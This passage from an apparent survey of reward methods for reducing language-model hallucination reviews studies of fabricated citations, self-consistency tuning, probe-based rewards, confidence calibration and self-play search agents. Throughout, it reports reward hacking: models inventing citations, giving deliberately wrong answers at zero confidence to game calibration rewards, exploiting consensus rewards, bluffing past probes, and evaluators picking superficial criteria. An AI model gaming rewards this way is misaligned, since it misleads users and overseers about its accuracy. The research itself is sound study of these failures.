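Rewards can also miss false content that a grader does not look up, such as an invented reference. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether models make up citations because training favours answers that look well supported. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to represent.

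Naboulsi registered the predictions before running any model, then asked twelve open models 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. The models were the base version and three successive post-training stages of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third about works that do not exist. Naboulsi checked whether the works the models cited were real, first using academic and legal databases and then using a language model with web search.

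The prediction about prompts held. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of post-trained models' responses that contained a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%, while the share for base models fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. Asking only for a longer answer had an effect 28 percentage points smaller than asking for citations. Base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they cite more accurately. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rise in post-trained models was almost unchanged, but the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated citations more often when asked for them.

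Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most on obscure works, where an honest answer is hardest to give and fabrication is an easy alternative. Instead, fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works. On obscure works, the share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The first test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

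A third prediction held, with a qualification. A simple preference model, given only surface features of citations and not whether the cited works existed, preferred the post-trained OLMo 2 model to its base version in 86% of pairs. The figure was only 52% among pairs with equal numbers of citations, so the preference model was rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing detail.

The fourth prediction was that a model's internal activations would reveal fabricated citations. A detector trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. One trained on citations reached an AUROC of 0.886 on new questions. Both results come from the 8B model, because Naboulsi could not afford the planned test on a 70B model.

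None of this shows that a reward caused the fabrication. Post-trained models may be better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources it does not know will invent some. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, before any preference or reinforcement stage. The last stage added no measurable increase across the three families, and for both Tülu models that stage was reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The rates are rough, since in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the citations that the checking process had marked as fabricated were real.

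### What intrinsic rewards add

Intrinsic rewards can also strengthen false reasoning and discourage abstention. But unlike an ordinary outcome reward, they can give a positive advantage to a rollout whose final answer is false, even on questions where the model has no correct answer to reinforce.

The effect of majority-vote training on abstention has to be inferred. Wei and colleagues found that voting among more of the untrained Llama model's responses reduced wrong answers and increased abstentions, so a majority-vote reward could reinforce "I don't know" on some questions. After training for accuracy alone, the model almost never abstained. Majority-vote training at that point would probably reward one guess over another.

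The effect on false reasoning is also an inference, because Atmakuru and Goyal used only answer keys. In their experiment, a false statement was not reinforced when it led to a wrong final answer, and the wrong answer made models more willing to reject the statement later. If a majority vote sets the reward in the bridge example, the false date, 1932, wins and is rewarded. Every invented detail in the five rollouts that reached 1932 would then become more probable, while the true statements in the reasoning that led to 1934 would become less probable.

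## Can a model's own signals reduce hallucination in long answers?

Training on signals from their own answers or activations has lowered the share of false claims that several models make in biographies and other long answers. In most of these experiments, however, researchers had first calibrated the signal on checked facts, and the answers often contained fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones.

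### Scoring one claim at a time

A program cannot count votes among whole biographies, so researchers have a language model split each answer into single claims, such as "She was born in 1951" and "She plays the cello", and score each claim separately. There are three main ways to score claims without looking anything up.

- **Frequency.** A program samples more answers to the same prompt and counts how many contain the claim. Alternatively, it turns the claim into a question and asks the model that question repeatedly.
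- **Judgement.** A program asks the model whether the claim is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score, often written P(True).
- **Activations.** A probe, which is a small classifier, estimates whether the claim is true from the numbers the network computes while processing it. Someone has to train the probe on claims with known labels, so the signal is internal but the labels usually come from outside.

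The two frequency measures can disagree. A model may mention a minor prize in only 20% of its biographies of a person, yet name it correctly every time someone asks. This claim scores 0.2 on the first measure and 1.0 on the second.

### An example with four claims

Suppose a model's biographies of one person draw on four claims, and the model includes each one independently of the others.

| Claim | True or false | Share of samples that include it |
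|---|---|---|
| A | True | 90% |
| B | False | 60% |
| C | True | 20% |
| D | False | 10% |

Answers contain an average of 1.1 true claims and 0.7 false ones. Precision, the share of all claims made that are true, is 61%. Coverage, the share of the two true claims that an answer includes, averages 55%.

The reward could also be a sum over all claims in an answer, where each claim contributes its frequency minus a fixed penalty of 0.5. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward of this form, but with correctness labels in place of frequencies. The penalty stops the model from increasing its reward by padding its answers. Claim A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.1, while C and D subtract 0.3 and 0.4, so the answer with the highest reward contains only A and B.

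If training reaches that answer, it removes the rare invented claim, D, but also the rare true claim, C. The common error, B, appears in every answer, up from 60%. Precision falls from 61% to 50%, and coverage falls from 55% to 50%.

Averaging the frequencies gives a different result.

| Claims in the answer | Sum of (frequency − 0.5) | Average frequency | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
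| A | +0.4 | 0.90 | 100% | 50% |
| A and B | +0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| A and C | +0.1 | 0.55 | 100% | 100% |
| All four | −0.2 | 0.45 | 50% | 100% |

The average is highest for an answer that contains only A, which is true but leaves out half of what the model knows. If the model has to make at least two claims, the highest-scoring answer includes the common error, B, because A with B scores higher than A with C. A frequency cutoff can't keep C and drop B, because B is three times as frequent as C.

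It also matters whether the scores stay fixed. If a program recounts the frequencies during training, after B has spread to every answer, B scores 1.0 and dropping it no longer raises the average.

### Factuality tuning from self-consistency

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. They sampled several responses to each prompt and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split them into claims and turn each claim into a question. The small model Llama-1-7B then answered each question 20 times. A claim's score was the share of those 20 answers in the largest group of matching answers. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the one with the higher average claim score became the preferred response in DPO training.

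As described, the score measures whether the 20 answers agree with each other, not whether they agree with the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and all 20 answers say that he plays the cello, the flute claim scores 1.0. The method therefore favours topics on which the model answers consistently, and may not penalise an occasional error on them.

The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer. The comparison model was trained on sampled answers without ranking them. The last column shows results for a variant that scored claims against Wikipedia.

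| Model and task | Comparison model, true / false | Self-consistency, true / false | Wikipedia check, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 2.9 | 14.8 / 3.8 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 17.1 / 2.0 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 |

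On biographies, self-consistency removed 60% to 76% of the false claims, along with 7% to 23% of the true ones. On medical questions, Llama-1 made 9% more false claims than before, but the share of claims that were false fell slightly because true claims increased more. The Wikipedia variant reduced false claims in all four tests without losing true ones.

The self-consistency training involved no fact-checking at any stage, so its result is evidence that agreement among a model's own answers can reduce hallucination. But the biographies were of well-known people with Wikipedia pages. A model's most consistent answers are more likely to be right about them than about obscure people, about whom it may have learned little or nothing.

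### Confidence rewards and knowledge-level consistency

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their method, KLCF, with a baseline that used self-certainty as the reward for long answers. Their tests included LongWiki and LongFact, two sets of prompts that call for detailed factual answers. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target, which is 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact.

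| Training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2% | 50.3% | 76.0% | 40.3% |
| Self-certainty | 58.0% | 50.5% | 77.4% | 39.7% |
| Claims checked by retrieval during training | 64.7% | 47.2% | 78.0% | 40.6% |
| KLCF | 59.7% | 66.3% | 78.3% | 66.8% |

Self-certainty, a purely intrinsic reward, raised precision and left recall almost unchanged in this test, so false claims became less common. These scores do not show whether the remaining errors became more confident or more systematic.

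Rewarding the model's own judgement worked less well. Training directly from the Qwen2.5-14B base with P(True) as the reward raised LongFact precision from 68.5% to 71.8% but lowered recall from 61.4% to 23.2%. The trained model made far fewer claims, as we would expect from the average in the four-claim example.

KLCF is meant to prevent this loss by also rewarding coverage. Before training, the researchers sample eight answers to each prompt from the base model and extract the claims. A verifier model checks each claim against a copy of Wikipedia. A filter removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, and the rest form a checklist for that prompt. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small scorer that estimates whether a new claim is true. During reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for covering the checklist without contradicting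 it and for making claims that the scorer rates as true.

Applied to the four claims, this method could include C and exclude B, which frequency cannot do. C has an 83% chance of appearing in at least one of eight samples, and would then go onto the checklist if Wikipedia supports it. B would stay off the checklist however often the model repeats it.

Li and colleagues also trained the base model with each part of the reward separately. These are the results on LongWiki.

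| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness scorer only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% |

The checklist alone encouraged the model to make more claims, including more false ones. The scorer alone nearly halved recall. Li and colleagues describe the reward as coming from the base model's internal knowledge, but they used Wikipedia to determine which of the model's claims counted as knowledge. They acknowledge that treating the base model's knowledge as a boundary could reinforce its errors, and rely on the Wikipedia check to correct those errors.

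### Probes on activations

Probes can also select training text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) had models write ten biographies of each person, split them into claims and kept the claims that a probe rated as true. Another model merged these into new biographies for training. If no claims remained, the training text was a refusal. The probes were trained on claims about 250 other people, which a program labelled by comparing them with Wikipedia.

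The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on people outside the training set. The training texts contained the same number of claims under each method, so their length cannot explain the differences between methods.

| Training text | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1% |
| Wikipedia articles | 54.9% | 10.1 | 27% |
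| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 29% |
| Own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 28% |
| Own text, claims accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29% |

The probe was a better filter than Wikipedia, even though it was trained on Wikipedia labels. One possible reason is that the probe selects facts the model has learned well, while filtering by Wikipedia also keeps lucky guesses, and training on those may encourage more guessing.

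About half of the total gain also appeared when the claims were chosen at random, so that half came from writing less and refusing more often. After training on the probe's selection, an answer contained roughly 8 true claims and 2 or 3 false ones, compared with 19 true and 44 false before. The shorter answers suit a reader who wants a brief, reliable summary, but not one who needs detail.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes as a reward and avoided this loss of detail. One probe marks the claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When the estimate is high, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and the original model rates whether it is clear and on topic. The reward is the product of these scores. All the probes were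 trained on labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by web search.

The full system made Google's Gemma 3 12B 58% less likely to hallucinate. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model was about 31% less likely to hallucinate, so much of the benefit came from monitoring the model as it wrote rather than from training it.

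Without inserted corrections, the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. Its activations also contained information that was missing from its stated judgements. The probes identified the best of 256 corrections nearly 15 percentage points more often than the model's own ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

A model trained against a probe could learn to evade the probe instead of making fewer false claims. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the starting model, so the trained model could affect the score only through the text it wrote. They found no sign of evasion after 360 training steps, but say that more training might change this. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the probes could have learned Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers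 audited its labels by hand.

### A reward from attention patterns

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used a different internal signal for questions that come with source passages. A language model has many attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. Jia and colleagues measured the size of each head's output, averaged over the answer, and kept the heads that best separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A small network learned to turn these measurements into a risk score, and then stayed fixed. The reward was

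α × (overlap with the reference answer) − λ × (risk score),

where α and λ set the weight of each part.

On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay within their sources, the method produced a smaller share of answers with unsupported claims than the strongest competing system. The difference was 10.7, 5.6 or 3.3 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The method used labels both in the TruthfulQA answers and in the reference answers for the reward.

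The risk score was trained to separate true statements from false ones, while RAGTruth measures whether the source supports the answer. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, an answer correctly dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and adds the number of rivets, which the source does not mention. That number may well be true, so a score for truth alone might not flag it.

### Agreement about what the model knows

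Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, applied a consensus reward to the separate question of whether a task is within the model's abilities. (Ren and colleagues' KnowRL is a different method, which checks facts in reasoning.) The model generates tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. If six of the eight judgements are "infeasible", the reward is 0.75, even if the task is feasible.

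The test used 1,000 questions from the SelfAware dataset, half of them unanswerable. After 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%. Consistency between the tasks the models generated and their later judgements also rose, from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen.

These scores are less impressive than they look. If F1 treats unanswerable questions as the positive class, a model that calls every question unanswerable would get 66.7%, which is higher than the trained Llama's score and only slightly lower than the trained Qwen's. The test also does not measure false statements in ordinary answers.

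The models quickly learned to exploit the reward by proposing very easy or very hard tasks, with wording that made agreement likely, such as requests to generate images. Kale and Dhami added filters for such keywords, near-duplicates and unnatural text. Apart from these filters, the only outside guidance was a small set of verified examples.

### Gaming a reward for confidence

Confidence rewards can fail even when an answer key is available. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied models that state a confidence c with each answer. The reward depends on c and on whether the answer is right. One family of rewards, based on the Brier score for forecasts, is

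1 − k × (1 − c)² for a correct answer,

−k × c² for a wrong answer.

If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of c = p, for any positive k. The expected reward is then p − k × p × (1 − p). A model can also earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence 0.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
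|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.64 | +0.48 | 0 |

With k = 2, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that preventing this requires both that stating the true probability of being right is always optimal and that a correct answer at near-zero confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. For the Brier family, the second condition means k cannot exceed 1.

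They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several such rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions about source passages, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. When the reward was for calibration alone, the model learned to give wrong answers with low confidence. Some models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0, which loses correct answers but does not mislead anyone.

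Without an answer key, a reward for confidence rewards the model for claiming certainty even when it is guessing. Suppose the reward equals the model's stated confidence, c, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p × c + (1 − p) × c = c, which is highest at c = 1 for any value of p.

A badly designed reward does not always cause visible damage in a short training run. In *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025) used a reward that is highest both for a correct answer at confidence 1 and for a wrong answer at confidence 0. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for one pass over 100 mathematics problems. On 100 other problems, accuracy rose from 34% to 37%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19. The share of correctly formatted responses also rose, from 52% to 96%, which may account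 for some of the improvement.

### What the successes have in common

Three features recur in the successful experiments: a scorer that stays fixed, credit for leaving out doubtful claims, and calibration on checked facts.

| Method | Scorer fixed during training | Check against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency tuning | Yes | None |
| KLCF | Yes | Wikipedia, before training |
| Text selected by a probe | Yes | Wikipedia labels for the probe |
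| Rewards from probes | Yes | Gemini with web search |
| Attention reward | Yes | True and false answers, plus reference answers |
| Agreement about feasibility | No | Small set of verified examples |

A fixed scorer isn't necessary for improvement, since Kale and Dhami's models improved while judging themselves. Nor is it enough to prevent exploitation, since Zhao and colleagues' models learned to exploit a fixed copy of the starting model by appending problems they had already solved. Fixed probes can also go out of date. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to a starting model to tell whether a question's answer could be derived. In ten runs where training made the model bluff, the probe still ranked derivable questions above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average underivable question now scored above the original cutoff, so the probe would have misclassified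 it as derivable. *Search-G1* (2026), a method for search agents, avoids this problem by refitting its probes as the model changes.

A fixed scorer without labels produced some gains on short answers. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a frozen model rank its own solutions by confidence and used the rankings to train a reward model. Accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 53.7% to 58.6% for one model and from 85.6% to 88.1% for another. Calibration error barely changed, going from 42.9% to 41.9% for the first model and from 12.2% to 12.5% for the second.

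Many of the gains in precision come from rewarding the model for leaving things out, but this can greatly reduce coverage, as it did with P(True) and the truthfulness scorer. Rewarding omission works better when the reward depends on whether the model can answer correctly. Under the three-way reward of Wei and colleagues, which required an answer key, abstention rose steadily on questions where every sampled response was either wrong or an abstention.

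Of the three features, only calibration on checked facts can distinguish common errors from common truths, but its benefit is hard to isolate. In Li and colleagues' comparison, self-certainty, which used no checked facts, came within two percentage points of KLCF's precision on LongWiki and LongFact, where KLCF's main advantage was in recall. On a third set of prompts, Factory, the gap in precision was about nine points (29.4% against 38.3%). A clean test would train the same model twice with the same reward, calibrating the scorer on checked facts in only one of the runs.

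Training on checked facts does not guarantee less hallucination either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods and found no substantial gain over the original model on any of four tests. One method, FAITH, uses semantic entropy and consistency across samples to estimate what the model knows, and also trains on reference answers. On SimpleQA, the original model abstained on 81% of questions and was wrong on 15%. After FAITH training, it never abstained and was wrong on 95%. Amatya and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training targets and a reward that favour very short answers, so the entropy signal may not be the cause.

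Another method, FactGRPO, rewards claims that retrieved evidence supports. It raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA from 15% to 53%, and 36% of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant. These runs used smaller training budgets than those in the original papers, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once. They did not test KLCF, self-consistency tuning or any reward based on probes.

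Their audit also raises doubts about how accurately such experiments count false claims. When two human annotators agreed about a claim the automatic checker had rejected, the checker was right only 65% of the time. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered measured precision by about 20 percentage points for the methods that produced long answers, which is more than most of the training methods changed it.

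## How far do the results apply to agents that search and write reports?

The results apply only in part. An agent that searches can find text that contradicts its first answer, while a model that votes among its own guesses cannot. Several methods that train search agents on questions the agents wrote themselves have made them more accurate on short factual questions. The risk of amplifying hallucination returns when the model also sets the standard for its own training, by writing the reference answers, grading its own reports or scoring its own memories.

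### Four assumptions

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, read the results and search again before it answers. Some agents answer with a report of several pages with citations.

Majority-vote training relies on short answers that a program can compare. An agent that has to find a name or a date produces such answers, but one that writes a report does not. Scoring individual claims instead of whole answers solves part of this problem.

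The proofs about majority voting also treat each question as one fixed prompt. An agent's rollouts start from the same question but read different pages, so each soon continues from a different text. The proofs still apply if the search engine always returns the same pages for the same query, because we can then treat an agent's queries, reasoning and answer as one long response. Searching can change which answer is most common at the start, but training on the majority vote still makes that answer more likely.

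For agents that search, it is less safe to assume that the same answer wins every vote, because an agent that learns to write better queries finds different pages, and a different answer may then get the most votes.

The assumption that fails most clearly is that the model gets no new information. Suppose that without searching, a model dates a bridge to 1932 in 60% of rollouts and to the correct year, 1934, in the other 40%. After reading a page with the right date, it answers 1934 in 90% of rollouts. If a share s of the rollouts find such a page, the probability of 1934 is

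0.4 × (1 − s) + 0.9 × s = 0.4 + 0.5s.

The correct year becomes the most common answer once more than 20% of rollouts find the page. At 70%, it gets three quarters of the votes, so training on agreement would reinforce it.

But s depends on the agent's queries. An agent that is sure of 1932 may not search at all, or may put the false year in its query and find pages about other bridges. If only one rollout in ten finds the right page, 1934 gets 45% of the votes, and training strengthens both 1932 and the poor queries that led to it. If a widely copied web page has the wrong year, rollouts may agree only because they all read copies of it.

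### Training on questions the model wrote

Most work on training search agents without human labels uses one model as both proposer and solver instead of voting on answers. The proposer writes questions with reference answers, and the solver tries to answer the questions by searching. The solver's reward resembles an ordinary outcome reward, but its usefulness depends on whether the reference answers are true.

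Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, take the answers from people. One round works as follows.

1. A program draws an answer from a list of 50,000, which the researchers collected from public training sets.
2. The proposer searches for facts connected with that answer and writes a question that leads to it.
3. Simple rules discard questions that are very short or contain the answer, and those the proposer wrote without searching.
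4. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tries to answer from the pages the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. If it does not reach the drawn answer, the program discards the question.
5. The solver answers each remaining question five times, using the search engine. It earns 1 for each match, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate.

The unrelated pages in step 4 prevent questions that make sense only to someone who knows which pages the proposer read. For example, a proposer that has read five biographies could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The question has a clear answer among those five pages, but nobody could answer it with a search engine.

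Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, do without the list of answers. The proposer starts from a Wikipedia passage, may search for more, and writes both the question and the answer. If k of the solver's n attempts match that answer, the proposer earns

(n − k)/(n − 1) when k is between 1 and n − 1, and 0 otherwise,

plus up to half a point for correct format. The purpose is to favour questions that are hard but solvable. With five attempts, the reward is 1 for a single match and 0.25 for four.

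*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the evidence. A frozen copy of the starting model judges whether the question is valid and whether the pages the proposer read support the answer. This copy also tries the question without searching, and the program discards any question the copy can answer from memory. The reward for a question then depends on how many searches its easiest successful solution took.

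Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, take the answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program follows a chain of relations in the database, such as from a bridge to its architect to the architect's birthplace. The proposer gets the chain and a Wikipedia passage for each entity, and writes a question whose answer is the end of the chain. Its main reward is

(average log-probability per token of the answer, given all the passages) − (the highest such value for any shortcut).

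The shortcuts are to use no passages, only the first passage, the results of a single search, or any one passage from the chain. If the answer has a per-token probability of 0.8 with all the passages and 0.3 with the best shortcut, the difference in log probability is about 0.98. A program then caps large differences and gives no reward for negative ones.

Like self-certainty, this reward uses the model's own probabilities, but works in nearly the opposite direction. It is low when the model already gives the answer from memory and high when reading changes what the model would say. Training therefore concentrates on facts that the model does not know or has wrong.

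| Method | Source of the reference answer | Main check on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | Public training sets | A larger model must reach it from the pages found |
| Dr. Zero | The proposer | Some solver attempts must match it |
| SearchMaster | The proposer | A frozen copy of the starting model must find it supported |
| Dr. Free | Wikidata | It must appear in a supporting passage |

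### How false answers get through

Dr. Zero has the weakest protection. Its proposer is prompted to support each step with a passage, but no separate check enforces this. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce but do not eliminate incorrect and ambiguous answers.

The difficulty reward can even favour such answers. Suppose the proposer misreads a passage and records 1932 as the year the bridge opened, and the solver gives that year in 20% of its attempts. The expected difficulty reward is 0.59, compared with 0.25 for a question whose true answer the solver finds 80% of the time. The reward does not distinguish between a hard question and a false reference answer, since either can lower the match rate.

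The solver then trains on the false pair. If one of its five attempts gives 1932 and the other four give the correct year, GRPO assigns the false answer an advantage of +2 and each correct one −0.5. A majority vote would have rewarded the correct year. If no attempt matches the false answer, all advantages are zero and the pair has no effect on the solver, so a false pair does damage only when the solver sometimes makes the same error.

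Qian and colleagues found a different fault when they reproduced Dr. Zero with two small models, each of which wrote 33,923 questions. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the proposer wrote about 99.995% of the supposedly multi-step questions without searching, and 96% of the answers already appeared in the starting passage. With Qwen3-4B, it wrote 85% of them without searching, and 84% of the answers were in the passage. These questions are too easy, but that doesn't make their answers false. An answer copied from the passage is probably more reliable than one pieced together over several searches, so methods that require longer chains of evidence need better checks.

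SearchMaster gives a rough measure of how often a model writes bad questions. Tan, Cao and colleagues had another language model, GLM-5, judge 10,000 questions from each of three set-ups. GLM-5 counted a question as invalid if the question gave away its answer or the retrieved pages did not support it. The invalid share was 28.7% for the starting model with a simple prompt, 15.8% when the prompt required an explicit chain of evidence, and 6.4% after training. By this measure, errors became less common as the model trained on its own questions, rather than being amplified.

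All of these checks test whether a page supports an answer, not whether the page is true. The difference is small for Wikipedia, which Search Self-play, Dr. Zero and Dr. Free used for training. It would matter more on the open web, where a false statement can appear on many pages, some of which language models may have written.

### Results and ablations

In the table, the "before" figures for Dr. Zero and Dr. Free are the best average that Yue and colleagues report for the untrained model with retrieval. Those two methods used the same seven question sets, but the others used different tests or scoring, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

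| Method and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5% | 49.5% |
| Search Self-play, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1% | 58.5% |
| Dr. Zero, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 27.0% | 32.6% |
| Dr. Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.4% | 37.2% |
| Dr. Free, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 27.0% | 37.5% |
| Dr. Free, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.4% | 40.1% |
| SearchMaster, Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2% | 51.5% |
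| SearchMaster, Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3% | 62.5% |

Dr. Zero scored close to Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-written questions and answers. Search-R1 scored 32.7% with the 3B model and 38.4% with the 7B model. SearchMaster trained both models only on an offline collection of documents, but they also improved on five tests that used the live web.

These gains in accuracy are real, since all the tests have known answers, but they do not show whether wrong answers fell by the same amount. If the agents stopped abstaining, wrong answers could have risen along with accuracy, as they did for the models Wei and colleagues trained with a two-way reward.

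The check on the questions accounts for nearly all of the gain in Search Self-play. Trained without the check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.5% on single-step questions and 36.7% on multi-step ones, barely above the 48.2% and 36.5% it scored before training. With the check, it scored 60.0% and 41.6%. Using seven unrelated pages instead of four lowered both scores.

As in the mathematics experiments, the solver's reward can look good after useful learning has stopped. In one run, Lu and colleagues gave the proposer a small penalty of 0.1 for each invalid question. This made the proposer write more randomly, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward still rose because the solver kept training on a stock of old questions.

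Longer training did not always help either. Dr. Zero's 7B model scored 36.6% after one round, 37.2% after two and 36.0% after three, while the 3B model improved in all three rounds. Yue and colleagues list entropy collapse in larger models and bias amplification as problems for future work.

In Dr. Free, both the database and the reward improved the results. With the 3B model, replacing the reward with one for difficulty lowered the average from 37.5% to 34.3%, and going back to questions that the proposer researched itself lowered it to 33.5%. Using the database chains without training the proposer gave only 30.6%, so true reference answers were not enough to make good training questions.

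Yue and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to majority-vote training on factual questions. They gave search tools to R-Zero, an earlier self-play method that, according to Lu and colleagues, validates its questions by majority vote. R-Zero averaged 25.6% accuracy with the 3B model, slightly below the 27.0% that the untrained model scored when given retrieved passages. Majority voting may not be the cause, because about 96% of the questions R-Zero wrote needed only one step, and it did worst on multi-step tests. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether R-Zero's errors became more confident or more systematic.

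### A model that grades its own reports

A long report has no reference answer to match. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, therefore have one model both write reports and grade them. In each round of their method, SCORE, the model first acts as the evaluator and chooses what to grade, such as factuality, coherence or the use of citations, and how much weight each gets. It then writes eight reports on the same question. As the evaluator again, it searches for evidence, checks claims and citations, and scores each report. The reward for a report is

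a × (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ),

where a is a score for the report's validity or accuracy, sⱼ is its score on criterion j, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion.

The evaluator has a separate reward for choosing criteria that lead to similar conclusions across the eight reports. A program measures similarity by comparing the words in the conclusions, giving more weight to rarer ones. This is an intrinsic reward for agreement, but it applies to the choice of criteria, not directly to the reports. Zhu and colleagues present it as a measure of stability, not correctness.

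Word overlap is a poor test of agreement about facts. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1934" share four of their five words, so they score 0.8 if all words count equally. Two correct conclusions worded differently could score much lower. If all eight reports give the same false year in the same words, the evaluator gets the maximum reward.

Several constraints limit the evaluator. A report earns no reward if the evaluator has not searched enough while grading it, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to a fixed reference. Every five steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also reviews training statistics and adjusts the rules, for example by making a criterion compulsory or requiring more searches. GPT-5.2 does not choose the final criteria or weights, but its involvement means the system is not purely self-graded.

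An ablation shows why such constraints matter. When Zhu and colleagues froze the report-writing role and trained only the evaluator, the share of valid citations fell sharply. They attribute this to the evaluator learning to choose superficial criteria, which produced very similar reports and discouraged careful citation. Two reports that cite different sources will differ more than two that cite none, so a reward for agreement can discourage the citations readers need to check a report.

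The choice of criteria also affects how much factual errors lower a report's score. One report on when Texas law permits deadly force to protect property omits the conditions that it be night-time and that there be no other means. It scores 7 for factuality under a general set of criteria, but 3 under criteria chosen for the question, which include the use of citations. The criteria chosen for another question, about AI replacing office workers, do not include factuality.

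### Citations before and after training

SCORE makes it possible to compare citation support before and after training. Zhu and colleagues tested their trained models in two existing agent programs, open-deep-research and gpt-researcher, on DeepResearchBench, a set of research tasks.

| Agent program and model | Valid citations, before | Valid citations, after | Overall score, before | Overall score, after |
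|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-deep-research, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.6% | 30.6% | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| open-deep-research, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 19.4% | 31.9 | 34.4 |
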